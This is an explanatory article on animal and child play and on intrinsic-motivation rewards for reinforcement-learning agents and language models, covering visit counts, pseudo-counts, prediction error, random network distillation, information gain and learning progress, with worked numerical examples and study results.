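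In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994) tested whether the play motive needs the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by removing it from newborn rats. Pairs without a cortex pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs, and each pin was shorter. But their play looked normal and was equally vigorous on a platform that recorded movement. They invited play as often as intact rats did, and when a rat without a cortex was paired with an intact one, the number of pins was normal. Panksepp and colleagues concluded that the rats' motivation to play was essentially intact and that clumsier movement and duller touch might explain why they pinned each other less.

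Play fighting can therefore start without the cortex. But the zona incerta, which monkeys seem to need for seeking novelty, also lies below the cortex, so this doesn't show that play and curiosity are separate systems. The two motives also share some chemistry. *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior* cites experiments in which changing dopamine activity changed how hard rats worked to play. The choice between a playful and a drugged partner is better evidence for a separate drive, since both partners were rats but only one would wrestle.

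### What play might be for

The oldest explanation of play is that it is practice for adult life. Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff (2001) proposed that it trains animals to cope with the unexpected, because a playing animal repeatedly loses control and recovers. Play may also teach social skills. Or it may have begun as a by-product, since well-fed young animals with protective parents have energy to spare and show fragments of adult behaviour before these are useful. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) mention dolphins that blow nets of bubbles to catch fish and may also blow bubbles when there are no fish.

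Field studies give mixed evidence on whether play benefits animals. Marmots that played more when young were more likely to become dominant, and bear cubs that played more were more likely to survive to weaning, though strong, well-fed cubs might play more and survive more often anyway. Detailed studies of wild meerkats found neither these benefits nor the others they tested for.

Deprivation experiments can separate cause from correlation, but the usual method, raising a rat alone, removes company as well as play. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* describes a better method, in which a clear plastic sheet with 98 small holes divided each cage. Two rats could see, hear, smell and touch each other through the holes but could not wrestle. Some pairs lived like this from 26 to 40 days of age and others from 21 to 45. Each pair then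 shared a cage normally until they were tested as adults.

Males that had missed play mated less as adults, were more aggressive, and were unusually keen to seek company. Females showed none of these changes. The mating result supports the practice theory, and so does the form of the play. Rats at play nuzzle the nape of the neck, as they do in courtship, whereas rats in a real fight bite the rump and flanks. The changes in aggression and sociability support the social-skill theory. So does another test, in which young rats of both sexes that were still behind the barrier did worse at freeing a trapped cagemate.

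The theory that play trains animals for the unexpected is less well supported. Rats raised in full isolation often grow up more anxious and do worse on tests of cognition, as the theory predicts, but the barrier had no effect on anxiety or on memory for objects. Some of the harm in the older experiments may therefore have come from loneliness. These results weaken the case for the theory but don't refute it, because neither the anxiety test nor the memory test exposed the rats to a sudden loss of control.

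The by-product theory is harder to test because it concerns how play began. The rat results show that play now affects development, at least in males, while the meerkat results are consistent with play having stayed a by-product in that species. Burghardt's view that play starts without a function and later gains one in some lineages allows for both results.

### Children who make things harder

Children's play also differs from exploration in that children invent problems for themselves, such as crossing a room without touching the floor, and go to trouble that gains them nothing. Chu and Schulz tested this with 38 four- and five-year-olds, each of whom did one errand and one game. On the errand, the experimenter asked for help getting a pencil or a box of stickers. In the game, the experimenter suggested that the child "play a game" of getting one. Some pencils were in a cup within easy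 reach, and others were stuck high on the wall. The stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path of dots on a carpet.

On the errand, 31 of the 38 children took the easy way, but in the game 25 of them did something harder. The difference was clearest with the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took a roundabout route in the game and none did on the errand. With the pencils, 13 of 19 chose the harder way in the game and 7 of 19 did on the errand, a gap that could be due to chance. The children who made things harder were methodical. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, at one point putting the stickers back to do another lap.

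The word "game" may have influenced the children. In a separate experiment, 14 of 24 children picked the less efficient of two cartoon characters as the one "playing" in all three stories. So children know that play looks inefficient, and may have acted out what they thought the adult wanted. But one child walked the spiral backwards without being told to.

A later experiment compared play with efficient search. A ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve. Opening the single drawer gives one bit of information, whereas opening one of the twelve gives only about a quarter of a bit. Children who needed the ball for a toy searched efficiently, but children playing hide-and-seek tended to choose the harder search, among the twelve drawers. Curiosity could partly explain this, because a hiding place with only one drawer leaves nothing to discover, but it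 explains the fifth lap of the spiral less well.

### Machines that set their own goals

A typical curiosity bonus rewards a single step, such as arriving at an unfamiliar screen. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, contrast this with agents that choose whole goals. Researchers call such agents autotelic, and *HERAKLES* (2025) describes them as able to generate, select and train on their own goals. A typical one works in a loop:

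1. The agent proposes a goal, such as putting the red block on the blue one.
2. It chooses actions with a policy that takes the goal as an input alongside the state.
3. A test compares the result with the goal and gives a reward if they match.
4. The agent updates its policy and picks another goal, often one at which it has been improving.

Asymmetric self-play, which Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets its goals from a second copy of the agent. The first copy, Alice, acts for a while and stops. The second, Bob, must then either repeat what Alice did or undo it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are:

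R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

R_B = −c × t_B

The constant c sets the scale of the rewards. Suppose Alice moves a block in 5 steps and Bob needs 20 to put it back. With c at 1, Alice gets 15 and Bob gets −20. Once Bob can do it in 5 steps, Alice gets nothing for that task and has to find another. Alice's own steps reduce the reward, so the best tasks are those just beyond what Bob can do quickly. The difficulty rises as Bob learns, without a designer writing a list of tasks.

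Language models can propose goals in words, which allows a much wider range of goals. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7, each alone, on a simulated island for 30 hours. They gave the agents blocks, a rock and a ring, but no task. The agents kept notes in text files, and the island reset every hour. The agents built towers, spelled words in blocks and bowled with the rock. One challenged itself to hop round a circle of eight blocks without touching the ground, much like the children's game "the floor is lava". Another checked its juggling record, decided that the catches hadn't been real, and started again under stricter rules.

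What the agents learned also helped them with some tasks. In a one-hour test of building five-block towers, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of 13 newcomers. In a task of putting objects on the island's highest point, experienced agents averaged 10.3 objects and newcomers 3.5. Experienced agents did no better at building a single tall tower, and one did badly because it had wrongly noted that placing blocks was not a reliable way to stack them.

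This looks more like play than anything a novelty bonus produced in the experiments above, yet the agents received no reward for it. Their instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and an automatic message told them to continue whenever they stopped, so it is hard to judge whether the behaviour was voluntary in Burghardt's sense. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the description, but even these agents, like any language model, had learned from text in which people describe games and hobbies. The behaviour meets several of the criteria for play but does not show that the agents have a drive to play.

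Language models' choices can also be much narrower than people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time, and most models did so more often. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game, largely by sticking to recipes they had already found, but did worse on a surprise test of all six potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to people, but repeated runs of the same model varied less than individual people did. Because the models chose from a fixed menu, the experiment tested how they select goals, not whether they can invent them.

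### What a curiosity reward leaves out

A single curiosity reward can make an agent handle objects and try variations, which can look like play for a while. But a novelty bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a familiar state, whereas rats wrestle in much the same way day after day. The appetite for play also grows after isolation, while a standard novelty bonus does not grow when the agent has been deprived of novelty.

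A curious agent might stay near a partner mainly because the partner's behavior is hard to predict, but rats also respond to how eager the partner is to play. In a 2004 experiment that Vanderschuren describes, group-housed rats did not come to prefer a place where they had met a partner that had just been isolated, probably because the partner was too eager. *Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics* reports that rats also pressed a lever more for a familiar companion than for a new one, whereas a novelty bonus would favor the new one. Asymmetric self-play supplies a partner, but one agent, Alice, is rewarded when the other, Bob, struggles, and her reward does not depend on whether Bob wants to continue. In rats, calls during play help the two animals swap roles and keep the wrestling from turning into a fight.

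An agent that invents a goal needs a reward for meeting the standard it has just adopted, and goal-setting agents have one. It is less clear whether children need a separate play drive for this. The child on the fifth lap of the spiral may enjoy controlling their actions or solving a small problem, and Rolls lists both as rewards in their own right. Solitary play could combine these rewards with curiosity, while wrestling and chasing could depend on a separate social reward.

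## How do rewards for novelty and prediction error work?

Rewards for novelty and prediction error usually shrink as an agent gains experience, so it has to find something new to keep earning them. Researchers developed these rewards largely on video games where points are rare, and some now use similar ones to train language models.

### The sparse-reward problem

The best-known test is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. A simple way to explore is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the action it rates best but picks one at random with a small probability ε (epsilon). This works when rewards are only a few steps apart. But if a reward requires ten particular actions in a row and each step offers four choices,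 random play succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

Montezuma's Revenge is a little easier at the start, because many routes lead to the first key. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random finds this key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Designers can add points for intermediate steps, such as reaching a ladder, but they have to choose these steps anew for every game, whereas they can reuse an intrinsic reward.

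### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward needs only a table of visits:

1. The agent arrives in a state and adds one to that state's count, n.
2. It computes a bonus of β/√n, where β sets the size of the bonus.
3. It adds the bonus to the game's own reward and learns from the total.

With β at 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the error in an average of n measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bonus is therefore large wherever the agent's estimates are still unreliable. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that in small environments a bonus of this kind limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behaviour. A bonus that shrinks as 1/n fades too quickly to give the same guarantee.

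Counting visits works in a maze with a few hundred squares, but it fails on video-game screens. The screen changes whenever an enemy moves, so the agent rarely sees the same one twice, and nearly every screen earns the full novelty bonus. The agent can earn as much by standing still while an enemy moves as by walking into a new room.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen something like the current screen. They used a density model, a program that learns from past screens how probable any given screen is. Let ρ be the probability the model gives the current screen, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen after training on it once more. If these were proportions from a real tally, with N earlier sightings among n screens, then:

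ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.10 to 0.12. The pseudo-count is 0.10 × 0.88 / 0.02, or 4.4. If the probability rises to 0.19 instead, the pseudo-count is only 0.9. A screen that changes the model a lot therefore counts as nearly new. Real screens have much smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same. Because the model generalizes, a familiar room with the skull in a new place gets a high pseudo-count even if that exact screen has never appeared before.

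Bellemare and colleagues checked this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their agent switched between waiting at the bottom and walking up every 250,000 frames. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting place about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, but the starting place correctly had the higher one.

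The method needs a density model that does not lower a screen's probability when it trains on that screen; otherwise the pseudo-count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which tried more powerful models, adds that the theory also requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

In the Atari experiments, the bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points in Montezuma's Revenge. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus regularly passed through 15 of the game's 24 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points.

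### Rewarding errors of prediction

Another approach rewards the agent for prediction errors. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) gave the agent a world model, a network that learns to predict the agent's next observation, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the model's errors. Once the model predicts observations in a place well, the reward there disappears, which is the "boredom" in the title. His *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) instead rewarded learning progress, meaning improvement in the model's predictions.

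*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) used 14 Atari games to test a bonus based on a model's prediction error. In one game, the model predicted resurfacing badly, so the agent earned a high bonus for resurfacing and learned to do it at the right time. In another, the scene changed too dramatically for the model to predict well, so almost every state earned the same bonus, which gave the agent no guidance.

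Predicting every pixel causes a further problem. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent cannot predict where each leaf will be, so it would keep earning reward for watching them. They therefore made predictions about features, a short list of numbers that a network extracts from the screen. Their method has five steps:

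1. In state s the agent takes action a and arrives in state s′.
2. An encoder network turns each state into a list of 288 features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
3. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder.
4. A forward model sees only φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
5. The agent receives the forward model's error as a reward.

The reward is:

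rⁱ = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(s′) − actual φ(s′)‖²

The double bars stand for distance, and η (eta) scales the reward. With only two features and η at 1, a prediction of (2, 1) and an outcome of (2, 4) are 3 apart, so the reward is 3²/2, or 4.5.

The inverse model is meant to filter out irrelevant details such as moving leaves. The leaves' movement doesn't help it predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training doesn't favor features that represent them. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to keep whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car with another driver. The method is less certain to keep the car, because a distant car may affect the agent in a few seconds without revealing anything about the agent's last action. The method also gives little protection against randomness that the agent's own actions trigger.

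Pathak and colleagues found the bonus crucial in a nine-room 3D maze where the only reward was a single point for finding a vest. The best route from the farthest room took about 350 steps. In Super Mario Bros., an agent given no game reward still crossed a significant part of the first level. It then explored later levels much faster than an agent starting from scratch.

### Playing without a score

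In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) extended the Mario experiment to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' only reward was prediction error. The researchers used game scores only for evaluation and hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, an agent can score well just by trying to stay alive.

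The study compared several kinds of features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with Pathak and colleagues' inverse-model features, and in 70% with features from a network with fixed random weights. The random features worked surprisingly well, possibly because Atari screens are simple and because features that never change give the forward model a steady target. The inverse-model features seemed to transfer better than the random ones to new Mario levels.

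In the video game Breakout, curiosity can lead an agent to score points. As the ball breaks bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent earns more curiosity reward by continuing. The agent learns to avoid losing all its lives because that brings back the full wall, which it has seen many times.

In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents scored below random play, which is already a low standard. This can happen when the score has little to do with exploring, or when the agent explores badly. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity did well in other games because designers are good at leading players from one new challenge to the next. If so, the agents succeeded partly because the games were made to hold people's interest and already gave points for novelty. That success may not carry over to tasks such as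 tidying a warehouse.

### Copying a random network

Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues published later in 2018, does not predict the future at all. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no useful meaning, but the same screen always gives the same list. The predictor network learns to produce the same lists from the screens the agent has visited. For a new screen s′, the bonus is the predictor's error:

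rⁱ = ‖predictor(s′) − target(s′)‖²

This measures novelty because neural networks usually make smaller errors on examples like those in their training data. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on pictures of many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new pictures of that digit. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every screen, and the bonus would then vanish even in unexplored rooms. This did not happen with ordinary training.

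The method also carries the novelty reward over into the next game, while points count only until the current game ends. Burda and colleagues explain the first choice by imagining a player, Alice, attempting a difficult jump to what may be a secret room. If losing the game ended all future reward, Alice would avoid the risk, but losing would only mean replaying some familiar rooms. Points stop at the end of each game because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose and repeat.

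The main experiments used 128 copies of each game at once and nearly 2 billion frames. The table gives average final scores for RND, the same algorithm without a bonus, and a version that rewarded forward-model error instead.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-model error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
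| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, random network distillation (RND) was the first method to beat the average human without copying human play or reading the game's internal memory. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one agent rewarded only by RND's bonus, not by the game's points, found 21. But the bonus made no useful difference on Solaris or Pitfall!, and on Private Eye it left the agent far below human level.

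RND also performs poorly on tasks that require long-term planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the final two doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut. Opening an easier door earns points immediately, and the novelty bonus for saving the key was too small to outweigh them, so the agent only occasionally kept enough keys.

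### Results on other games

These scores are hard to compare with earlier ones because the agents differed in their learning algorithms and training time as well as their bonuses. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested each bonus with the same strong learning algorithm and 200 million frames of training. They tuned each one on Montezuma's Revenge and then tried it on other games.

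On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy exploration did poorly and the bonuses helped. The 2016 pseudo-count bonus did as well as the newer methods, scoring about 5,000 points. But on five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy. Much of the apparent progress on those games had probably come from better learning algorithms.

Bonuses could also hurt performance when points were easy to find, because the bonus mainly distracted the agent from those points. On a set of mostly easy games, the pseudo-count agent did worse than ε-greedy on every game except Seaquest, while RND and Pathak and colleagues' method only matched ε-greedy.

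The benchmark's results are compatible with RND's score of 8,152, because the benchmark used RND's bonus without treating points and novelty separately and trained on about a tenth as many frames as RND. However, the results show that success on Montezuma's Revenge is a poor predictor of success on other games.

Later methods have improved on RND by making its bonus behave more like a count. An RND error has no fixed relation to the number of visits, since it depends on how quickly the predictor learns. Distributional RND, or DRND, uses several random target networks and gets better results. In *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) draw a new random target from a bell curve on each visit. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from the centre of the curve is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance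 of the draws. The bonus after four visits is therefore a quarter of its value after one, provided the predictor has learned well. Fang and colleagues report better exploration in a range of environments, and their method becomes ordinary RND when the variance is close to zero.

### Language models that reason

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models. In a common method, the model writes out its reasoning on a math problem and receives a reward if a program confirms the final answer. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Early in training, the model often settles on a few ways of reasoning and stops trying others that might work better.

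Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to solve this with counts in *CDE*. They converted each response into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and planned to reward responses in rarely used cells. Most responses fell into the same few cells or their neighbours, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then used the model's own probabilities. If a response has T tokens and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to p_T, the bonus is:

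B = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

A response whose tokens all had probability 0.9 gets a bonus of about 0.11, and one whose tokens all had probability 0.5 gets about 0.69. Nonsense would also get a high bonus, so Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. Suppose the ordinary reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the cap is 0.5. An unusual right answer can then get a total of up to 1.5, while an unusual wrong answer gets at most −0.5 and a confident wrong answer stays close to −1.

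The bonus raised the share of correct answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from about 21% to 23.5% for a model with 4 billion parameters. The average across four benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 50.6. A constant bonus gave no gain on average. The best results came from keeping the bonus high at first and then removing it. The bonus also helped keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. Without it, the model gradually became as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

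Dai and colleagues tested another bonus, closer to the methods for games. Several estimators, each trained on a different part of the data, predict the reward a partial answer will lead to, and the model earns a bonus where they disagree. With four estimators, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.5. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also rewards reasoning steps that the model gave low probability, with a penalty that stops a few very improbable tokens from dominating.

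### Language models that act

A model that acts in an environment can also get stuck repeating itself. It may try the same invalid action until it runs out of steps, or walk back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, discourage this with a penalty instead of a bonus. Each time the agent receives an observation it has already received in the same episode, it loses one fortieth of the reward for success, so five repeats take away an eighth. New observations don't change the reward, so the agent cannot gain any by wandering in search of novelty.

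The penalty also teaches the model which actions are possible. Many failed actions produce the same message, so after the first such failure in an episode, the agent receives the penalty for each later one, even if it tries a different action. The method relies on exact matches between texts, so it suits environments with fixed messages. If every message contained a random number, no observation would repeat and the penalty would never apply.

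Dupty and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. It succeeded in 94.0% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 78.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier method they list scored 90.6% and 67.1%, but it also used a different learning algorithm. A better test compared two briefly trained models that differed only in the penalty. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, 61.8% of observations were repeats for the model trained without the penalty, compared with 36.6% for the model trained with it. The agent found the object it needed in 64.8% of episodes without the penalty and 85.9% with it.

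### Exploration without a bonus

The model was penalized for repeats only during training. Its weights were fixed by the time of these tests, and it still looked in new places. A model can therefore keep exploring in a way it learned from an intrinsic reward after that reward is removed.

A model can also learn to explore without a reward for novelty or prediction error. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a model play games such as twenty questions, Wordle and Battleship many times, then trained it to prefer the attempts that succeeded in the fewest turns over those that failed or took much longer. Good questions lead to quicker wins, so the model learned to ask them. In one test, it had 20 trials to find which of several options had the highest average reward. Training on the other games alone raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%, but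 such training barely helped with the code-breaking game Mastermind. Tajwar and colleagues distinguish this from intrinsic motivation because the model seeks only the information that a task requires.

"Curiosity" can also refer to a rule applied when a model is in use. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), when an agent operating a phone is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, it looks up information and writes itself a reference card. The uncertainty triggers the search but is not used as a training reward.

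Agents can find useful information without using it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted solutions to tasks in the agents' environments. The agents often found these solutions but ignored them in most runs, even under the best conditions. Restricting the agents to a single command-line tool roughly doubled how often they used what they found, while training them on a narrow set of tasks made them less likely to use it.

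### Is varied output the same as curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents mostly produce varied outputs and do not investigate. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors. They propose that an agent is curious only if it:

- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions
- improves those predictions while it acts
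- chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them
- keeps what it has learned after the original observations have left its working text

An agent with open-ended curiosity would also choose its own questions. Suppose two agents studying a new material each generate varied hypotheses. The first tests them in an arbitrary order, which is not investigation. The second investigates by working out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then running the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart.

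By this standard, Dai and colleagues' probability bonus rewards the wrong thing, because it measures how unusual the model's own text is. A model could earn the bonus by writing an odd proof without learning how anything outside it behaves. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that such bonuses are useful and object only to the name. One defence of the bonus is that a mathematics problem offers little else to predict, since the environment's only feedback is whether the answer is right.

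Amayuelas and colleagues grant that language models may meet the first two conditions, since the models' predictions improve as observations build up in the text they are working from. But the improvement disappears with the text, and nothing makes the model choose actions in order to learn. Reinforcement learning does change the weights permanently, but usually before the model is put to use, so the model cannot revise its weights in response to what it has just seen. The researchers consider the conditions achievable, and name WorldLLM as a system that already meets all four. It keeps a list of written hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results come in and acts where its predictions are worst.

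The definition excludes some well-known methods for games. Pathak and colleagues' agent predicts the results of its actions and improves those predictions as it plays. RND and visit counts do not predict what an action will do, so the first condition, taken literally, rules out both. They measure novelty, which can lead an agent to the same places as curiosity without giving it a model of what it finds there.

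Amayuelas and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. When two actions are equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear if experimenters remove the intrinsic signal. Dupty and colleagues' model kept exploring after the penalty was gone, perhaps because searching helps to find objects, or because training had left it with what Rolls would call a habit.

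## How do rewards for learning progress, information gain and control work?

Information gain and learning progress reward an agent for learning, whereas an agent can earn a reward for novelty or prediction error without learning anything. Empowerment is a reward for control, and it can stay high long after the agent has stopped learning. Information gain, learning progress and empowerment are all harder to calculate than a count of visits.

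### A switch, a coin and a television

Suppose an agent can press a switch that always turns on a light, toss a fair coin, or look at a TV that shows one of 50 pictures at random. The agent predicts by counting. Before it starts, it acts as if it had already seen each possible outcome once, so it gives the light an even chance of coming on. After k presses, its probability that the next press will turn on the light is:

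p = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

The surprise at an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. At the first press, p is 1/2, so the surprise is 1 bit. After ten presses, p is 11/12, and the surprise has fallen to about 0.13 bits. The coin's surprise stays near 1 bit, because more tosses only confirm that heads and tails are equally likely. The TV's surprise starts at log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and stays there.

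These figures depend partly on the agent's starting assumptions. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) uses a predictor that divides a single imaginary observation among all the outcomes. With that predictor, the surprise at the switch would fall to 0.07 bits after ten presses, but the coin and the TV would behave as before.

A novelty bonus of 1/√n does fade for the TV, but slowly. By the hundredth trial, the bonus for the lit lamp is 0.1. Each face of the coin has come up about 50 times, so its bonus is 0.14, while each TV picture has appeared only about twice and its bonus is still about 0.7. The bonus for the pictures falls to 0.1 after about 5,000 looks. If the TV showed static that never repeated, the bonus would not fade at all.

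### Information gain

Information gain compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

IG = KL(p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ))

Here θ (theta) is whatever the agent is unsure of, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, and D is the new observation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is the average, over all possibilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, with each possibility weighted by its new probability.

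For example, an agent might assign a probability of 0.5 to a light switch always working and 0.5 to it never working. If the first press turns on the light, the probability that the switch works rises from 0.5 to 1. The information gain is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and further presses provide no more information.

The counting agent learns more slowly because it considers every probability of success from 0 to 1. Its first press provides 0.28 bits of information, and a press after ten successes provides about 0.005 bits. The first coin toss also provides 0.28 bits, because the agent starts with equally little knowledge of the coin and the switch. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, another toss provides about 0.007 bits.

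If the pictures come up equally often, the first look at the TV gives 0.60 bits of information gain, a look after 100 others gives 0.22, and a look after 5,000 gives 0.007. Information gain falls towards zero for the switch, the coin and the TV, but it takes longest for the TV because there are 50 probabilities to learn. An agent that seeks information gain may therefore watch random pictures for quite a while, learning that no picture is more common than the rest.

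The counting agent can calculate these numbers exactly. A neural network has far too many weights for that, so designers have to approximate its beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, did this with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of values. Their method works as follows:

1. The network predicts what will follow an action.
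2. The agent acts and observes the result.
3. The network adjusts its distribution over weights to fit the observation.
4. The agent receives the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one as an intrinsic reward.

The adjustment uses variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for one close to the exact answer. Agents with this reward did significantly better than agents with simple exploration rules on several tasks involving continuous movement. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) tests a similar reward on a compressed description of the agent's observations. The calculation still takes a lot of computing power, and Hou and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale to images, for example in Atari games or robotics.

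Gruaz and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating small worlds of 100 states, with rooms and corridors. They also used a simpler measure, which compares the agent's predictions about the next state before and after each move. Agents seeking information gain were usually the best at finding every state and building an accurate model. Agents seeking novelty were the best at spreading their visits evenly.

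The results depended on the world's layout. An agent seeking information gain tries every untested action, which helps in a maze with many branches but slows exploration where many actions lead back to the same room. Novelty seekers discovered states faster in those worlds. An equal mixture of the two rewards came close to the best score in every type of world. Gruaz and colleagues gave their agents perfect memory and efficient planning, so the ranking might change for agents with neither.

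### Learning progress

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error from one period to the next:

LP = (average error in the earlier window) − (average error in the later window)

If error is measured as surprise over windows of five trials, the agent's average error on the switch is 0.52 bits in the first window and 0.17 in the second, so learning progress is about 0.34 bits. Between the second and third windows, it is only 0.07 bits because the agent has little left to learn. For the coin and the TV, learning progress stays around zero.

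The coin example shows how learning progress differs from information gain. The agent's starting odds for the coin happened to be right, so tossing it made the agent more certain of them without improving its predictions. This counts as information gain but not as learning progress. If the agent had started out expecting heads 90% of the time, its average surprise would have fallen from 1.74 bits towards 1, giving a total of 0.74 bits of learning progress.

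The table shows how each reward changes between the first trial and about the hundredth, assuming that the coin's faces and the TV's pictures come up equally often.

| Reward | Switch | Coin | TV with 50 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, in bits | 1 → 0.01 | 1 → 1 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Novelty bonus, 1/√n | 1 → 0.1 | 1 → 0.14 | 1 → 0.7 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0.28 → below 0.001 | 0.28 → 0.007 | 0.60 → 0.22 |
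| Learning progress | Positive → near 0 | Around 0 | Around 0 |

These zeros for learning progress are averages, and a single measurement can be far from zero. After two heads in a row, the counting agent gives heads a probability of 3/4. Another head would then have a surprise of 0.42 bits, and a tail 2 bits. An agent that compared only a few tosses could easily conclude that it was improving or getting worse. Averaging over more tosses reduces this error, but the agent then takes longer to detect real progress.

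Hou and colleagues use a second network instead of a long window. It learns to predict the error that the agent's previous model would have made in a given situation. The reward is this expected error minus the current model's actual error. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the average is necessary, because subtracting the current error from that of a single earlier model can give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. Individual rewards can still fluctuate because the current error comes from one observation.

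### Robots that move on to harder activities

An agent that follows learning progress should change activities as it learns. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) illustrates this with four activities. One is so easy that the agent's errors are low from the start, and another is so hard that they never fall, so the agent soon leaves both alone. In a third activity errors fall quickly, and the agent concentrates on it until progress levels off. It then moves to the fourth, where progress has become faster, possibly because of skills it learned in the third.

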